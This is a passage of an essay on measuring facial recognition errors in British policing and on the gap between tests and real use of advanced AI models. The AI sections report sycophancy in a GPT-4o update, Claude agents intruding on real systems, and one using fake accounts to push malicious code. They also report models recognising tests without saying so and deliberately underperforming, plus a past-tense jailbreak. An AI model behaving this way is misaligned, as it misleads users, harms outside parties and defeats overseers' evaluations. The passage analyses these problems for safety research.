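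The College of Policing tells forces to report their false alert and detection rates to the senior officer responsible. Its suggested limit of one false alert per 1,000 faces is too loose to warn of a problem in London. It would have allowed about 4,650 false alerts in the 2026 deployments up to mid-October, when the force recorded 17.

A better alarm would be based on the system's own past rate of false alerts. London averaged just under two a month. At that rate, six or more would occur by chance in about one month in 100, so six in a month would be a good reason to check for a faulty camera, a bad watchlist picture or an unannounced update.

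The Home Office requires independent bias testing of algorithms that it supplies or pays for. This requirement does not cover software that a force buys with its own money, although the equality duty still applies. In March 2026 the ICO said that all forces should routinely test for bias, whether it comes from the technology, its training data or the choice of people on the watchlist.

### What the Information Commissioner found

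The ICO published findings from audits of five police forces on 18 August 2026. The forces accepted all 107 of its recommendations at least in part, according to Winson's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight for staff*. They needed better training and records, proper sources for the images they searched, and checks on accuracy and bias. Compliance was better for live facial recognition than for retrospective searches, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts*.

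The forces probably differed a good deal. South Wales and Gwent received 17 recommendations between them, several about the dates and version numbers of documents. If both forces are among the five, the other three received about 30 each on average.

An ICO audit is no substitute for measuring errors. In Wales, the auditors read policies, interviewed staff, inspected selected records and watched demonstrations. They concluded that processes were "delivering data protection compliance", which a force could achieve without knowing its miss rate. The regulator also depends on what police and the Home Office tell it. It learned of the bias in national database searches more than a year after police chiefs did, although it was in regular contact with both. In response, elected police and crime commissioners said that policing could not be left to "mark its own homework", according to Biometric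 Update's *UK oversight bodies seek clarity on facial recognition bias, cooperation on governance*.

The government plans to replace what it calls fragmented oversight with a new statute and an independent body that can monitor compliance and enforce standards (Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026)). William Webster, the current biometrics commissioner, welcomed the plan but asked who would decide whether a technology works, how national technical standards would emerge and whether the new body would have enough resources (Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026)). Those details matter more for monitoring than the body's legal powers, because an inspector who cannot commission a field test has to rely on the force's own figures.

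### European and American rules

The EU's AI Act largely prohibits police from using live facial recognition in public spaces and classes most other police uses of facial recognition as high-risk. Providers of high-risk systems must collect performance data throughout the system's life. Users must monitor the system, report serious incidents and keep its logs for at least six months. Two competent people must separately confirm a facial recognition match before anyone acts on it, though EU or national law can exempt the police.

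Most of these duties do not apply yet. An amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Police systems generally fall under the earlier date. Even then, the Act will not set a maximum error rate or a minimum sample size for monitoring.

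An April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office told federal agencies to test high-impact AI before using it and to monitor it afterwards. It does not bind state or city police, who are subject to local rules that vary. New York City requires its police to disclose their surveillance technology, and Detroit agreed to audit past cases as part of its 2024 settlement with Robert Williams. A 2020 Washington State law requires agencies to test face recognition in operational conditions before using it for important decisions, and requires vendors to enable independent tests of accuracy and bias.

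Disclosure rules of New York's kind tell the public which systems police have, but they don't require anybody to count the errors.

### Costs and objections

The staff time needed for monitoring varies greatly between methods. Fifty officers could each walk past a camera ten times in a day, but checking 400 signed reports against body-camera footage, at an hour each, would take one person ten working weeks. A small force could not do this for every product it uses, so it makes sense for forces to share tests of the software and spend their own time on what differs locally, such as cameras, pictures and staff.

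Some checks would also intrude on the people they are meant to protect. If police kept the faces of everyone who did not match, auditors could look for misses, but police would hold biometric records of millions of people who had done nothing to attract attention. That seems unjustified when tests with volunteers can give a better estimate of how often the system misses people. Recording the ethnicity of people stopped after a false alert is less intrusive, and it is hard to check for unequal treatment without it.

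Vendors often resist disclosing how their products work. Oswald, McCartney and colleagues report in *Government consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement* that police officers they interviewed were vulnerable to "snake oil", with vendors repackaging ordinary language models as specialised products. A force can measure errors without the source code if its contract lets it run tests and publish the results, and requires the vendor to give notice of every update. It may still need the vendor's help to find out why the errors happen.

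A different objection is that monitoring helps to legitimise a technology that police should not use at all. Big Brother Watch calls live facial recognition a mass surveillance tool that could make London feel like "an open prison". A lower error rate would not address that concern, and might encourage more scanning. The Metropolitan Police cited its legal victory and public support, then said the question was "no longer whether we should use Live Facial Recognition".

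Accuracy cannot settle whether police should scan crowds, but published errors help opponents of the practice. Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) used British Transport Police's own figures, from more than 330,000 scanned faces, to call the force's pilot a failure. Withholding such figures would not have stopped the scanning. To separate whether a use is acceptable from how accurate it is, Oswald and colleagues suggest that an independent regulator authorise high-risk uses in advance, that police use only certified technology, and that some uses remain forbidden however well the technology performs.

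## What the police record implies for testing advanced AI

Unlike a face matcher, which does one job, the general-purpose models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude write, program, analyse pictures and give advice. Companies also run these models as agents, which use software tools to carry out long tasks with little supervision. Developers test the models before release, but as with police tools, the results may not match how they behave in use. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, describes an "evaluation gap" between models' performance in tests and in the real world.

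In one study, models retrained to sound warm were 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores were similar to those of more reliable models, so a buyer comparing the scores would have seen little sign of the problem.

### A ChatGPT update that passed its tests

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing it four days later and explained the mistake in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

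OpenAI tested the update on stored sets of questions, asked experts to try it, and ran an A/B test that gave the new version to a small number of real users. The results on the stored questions generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the update. Some experts felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests used to approve the release measured sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of honest advice. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users.

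The choice of measure contributed more to this failure than unrealistic test conditions did, because the A/B test measured real people using the real product. People often like flattery, so a more sycophantic model could get better ratings, much as false alerts could raise ShotSpotter's contract score in New York. OpenAI had also trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have caused some of the flattery.

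OpenAI now says it should have paid more attention to the experts' unease. It has promised to test for sycophancy and to treat it as a reason to block a release. Through monitoring, the company noticed the problem within two days of completing the rollout. But about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a few days of bad advice could have reached many of them.

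### What an average score hides

Evolv's weapon scanner got a high average score in its stadium test despite often missing knives. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) looked for similar weak spots in language models. Its benchmark has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants.

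The researchers asked each model every question six times. They used the answers to estimate how often the model would get all four variants right four times each, which takes 16 correct answers in a row. The table gives results for four models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The last two columns give the same 16-answer measure for two types of question.

| Model | Correct on a single try | All 16 correct | All 16, maths and algorithms | All 16, vision |
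|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 97.5% | 69.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 83.3% | 62.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 75.2% | 51.5% |

GPT-6.2 Astra had a 97.8% success rate and kept failing the same few questions. If its mistakes had fallen at random, it would have given 16 correct answers in a row only about 70% of the time, but it did much better than that. A single try can reveal such a consistent failure if the test includes the right question. Across all 18 models, though, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model sometimes got right, and finding those failures takes repeated tries.

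Success on one question was also limited evidence that a model would succeed on a similar one. In one group of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant but made few mistakes on the other three. A tester who used only one of those three would probably have concluded that the models could do the task.

These results exaggerate how unreliable the models are in ordinary use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed. Individual volunteers correctly answered the main question in 91% of groups, a lower share than the best models. But people found maths and logic hardest and pictures easiest, while models did the opposite. A person checking a model's work may therefore look most carefully at the parts the model is least likely to get wrong.

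### Agents and the people around them

In Baltimore County, armed police went to a school because a principal missed the cancellation of a false alert. Poor procedures have also contributed to incidents with AI agents, but an agent can do much more harm than a camera when the controls around it fail.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during tests of their hacking ability. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Checking the test network before starting would have revealed that error, whereas measuring Claude's hacking skill more accurately would not.

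Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 test records. That search missed some records, which led to the discovery of a fourth case, so the company widened the search to about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

In a test of Claude Mythos 5, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, deliberately gave the model internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside its task that affected real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in one case the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code.

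AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says it has since tightened internet access, begun monitoring tests as they run and reconsidered how the tests are designed. These changes were sensible, but they make realistic testing harder. An agent without internet access can do less damage, but its conditions are also less like those a real attacker would give it. Police don't face this trade-off when they test facial recognition by sending volunteers past a camera.

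By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). The company rated two of the latest four "critical", but discovered and disclosed them only months after they happened. Another case became public because Reuters reported that agents had hijacked a German wiki forum (MacDonald, 2026, *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*).

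The 19 cases are therefore a minimum, like the known wrongful arrests after face searches. By 26 September OpenAI had warned more than 100 organisations about misaligned agent activity, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). One incident can affect several organisations, so that figure isn't a count of incidents either. Calculating an error rate would also require the number of tasks the agents had carried out, which neither figure includes.

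### Models without a fixed task

Testers can describe a face matcher's performance with two error rates, but not a general-purpose model's. The model's errors may be false statements, harmful instructions or unauthorised actions, and nobody has a list of everything people will ask it to do.

Small changes in the wording of a request can also change how a model responds. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which people got round a model's safety training by putting a harmful request in the past tense. They say that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantified assurances that a model will avoid specific harmful behaviour.

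I think this uncertainty is often less of an obstacle for a buyer than for a developer. A police force that wants a model to draft reports can have its officers check the drafts against footage of its own cases and get an error rate for that use. It doesn't need to know how reliable the model is at everything else. The developer has to decide whether to release the model to everybody.

Many products depend on a few models, and Bengio and colleagues warn that a fault in one model can spread to every product that uses it. An update to one model could therefore make many buyers' test results out of date at once.

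### Models that recognise a test

Face-matching software processes a test volunteer in the same way as any other passer-by, but a language model reads the test itself and may recognise it as a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend).

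Earlier models could also distinguish tests from real use to some extent. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) studied the internal activity of Llama-3.3-70B, a model anyone can download. A simple statistical classifier could use that activity to separate test questions from real ones, and it correctly identified existing safety tests as tests.

Models don't always mention that they have recognised a test. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. The figures for the previous model were 72% and 11%. Counting how often a model writes that it is being tested may therefore greatly underestimate how often it detects a test.

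A test is weaker if the model recognises it, because the model may behave differently when it thinks nobody is testing it. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 tasks and sees no misconduct. By the 3/*n* rule, the true rate is probably below 0.3% if the runs resemble real use. Now suppose the model suspected a test in 960 of the runs. Only the other 40 show how it behaves when it doesn't suspect one, so the true rate could be as high as about 7.5%. Getting the limit back down to 0.3% would take about 25,000 runs if the model suspected a test in the same share of them.

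That calculation gives no weight to the 960 runs, which is too pessimistic if the model behaves much the same either way. A model can consider that a task might be a test without believing it or acting on it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a separate measure from Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the audit records, the model's internal activity suggested that awareness of a test had influenced a substantive choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how large the effect was, or whether it made the model behave better or worse.

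Tests could understate or overstate the danger of an advanced model. Apollo Research (2026), which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, warns that a model capable of deception could appear harmless in a test and act differently once people are using it. But a model that treats its environment as a simulation might also attack a computer that it would leave alone if it treated the computer as real, in which case the test would exaggerate the danger.

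Newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5 after the AISI incident, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models recognised the test. Improvements from better training should carry over into use, while good behaviour that depends on recognising a test might not.

It would help to know how often the same model identifies ordinary tasks as possible tests. If the rate is also 96%, the test conditions are closer to real use than that figure suggests, but if it is 5%, the developer has mostly tested the model in a state that its users will rarely encounter.

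### Tests that gave useful forecasts

Some tests of general-purpose models have predicted where later models would fail. Kelly and colleagues chose their questions between May and July 2026, using the mistakes of seven models. They then tested 18 models, 16 of which came out after they had finished choosing the questions. The newer models did worst on pictures, as the older ones had, and visual mistakes made up 73% of all wrong answers. The choice of questions affects that percentage, but the newer models also succeeded less often on vision questions (83%) than on maths and algorithms (98%).

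The researchers started with mistakes that users had posted on social media, then wrote new questions of the same kinds. AISI took a similar approach with RealityTest, published in June 2026, which is based on how real users ask whether they are talking to an AI. It covers five languages, in text and speech.

Tests built from real use should be more relevant, and they may be harder for a model to recognise as tests. Their main limitation is that they cover only what people already do. OpenAI says it had seen much less use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice a year before the sycophantic update, so a test built from conversations from that time might have given little weight to the uses in which flattery did the most harm. Social media posts are also a biased sample, because people share the mistakes that are funny or surprising.

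Even when a test uses realistic questions, somebody has to compare the score with what happens in use to find out whether it predicts the error rate. I know of no comparison for a general-purpose model as direct as the one for London's face recognition cameras.

Failures during a test can still improve a forecast. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that misaligned behaviour would cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents in hacking tests. Nobody can say whether "low" is right, but raising the estimate was a reasonable response to evidence that its models could act more aggressively than it had expected.

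### When monitoring would come too late

Police forces can learn from false alerts because they are common and most do limited damage. OpenAI was likewise able to release a model that flattered users, notice the problem and restore the old version. But if a model helped somebody make a biological weapon, the first recorded failure could be a catastrophe. For harms of this kind, monitoring after release cannot replace testing beforehand.

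Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released new models with additional safeguards in 2025 because pre-deployment tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. The companies treated the lack of a clear answer as a reason for caution, much as the Court of Appeal in the Bridges case would not let South Wales Police rely on a lack of evidence that its software was biased.

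Anthropic's system card shows how such a test can affect a release. The company judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. It released a version with stronger safeguards, Fable 5.1, to the general public and gave direct access to Mythos 5.1 only to people and organisations it had vetted.

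These tests measure what a model can do when somebody tries hard to get dangerous help from it, because a sample of ordinary conversations is unlikely to include one that leads to serious harm. Suppose one conversation in 10 million does. A developer who checked 100,000 random conversations would have about a 1% chance of seeing an example. If 500 million people then had one conversation each in a week, about 50 of those conversations would lead to serious harm.

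Testers therefore use red-teaming, in which people or programs deliberately search for the worst behaviour they can produce. This finds rare failures much more efficiently, but it doesn't measure how often they occur in use, and Bengio and colleagues stress that finding no risk doesn't mean the risk is low. They also note that models have deliberately underperformed in some experiments. If a model did this in a test of its weapons-related abilities, the developer could release it with too few safeguards.

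Monitoring can still help prevent severe harm, because near misses can reveal a weak safeguard before anyone gets past it. The time this gives a developer to respond depends partly on whether it can undo the release. OpenAI took about 24 hours to return fully to the earlier GPT-4o, but a developer that has published a model for anyone to download cannot recall the copies. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses reversible and irreversible threats separately, which seems right, because evidence gathered after release is much less useful when nobody can act on it.

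Caution before release also has drawbacks. Anthropic says that Fable 5.1's safeguards will block some harmless requests, and Bengio and colleagues warn that acting on weak evidence can entrench measures that don't work. They call the choice between acting early and waiting for better evidence an "evidence dilemma".

Releasing a model to a small group first is a partial compromise, and OpenAI plans to do this for some updates. It should work well for detecting a fault like flattery, which affects many conversations. It is unlikely to reveal a danger that depends on one malicious user in a million, because a trial with 1,000 typical users has only about a one in 1,000 chance of including such a user.
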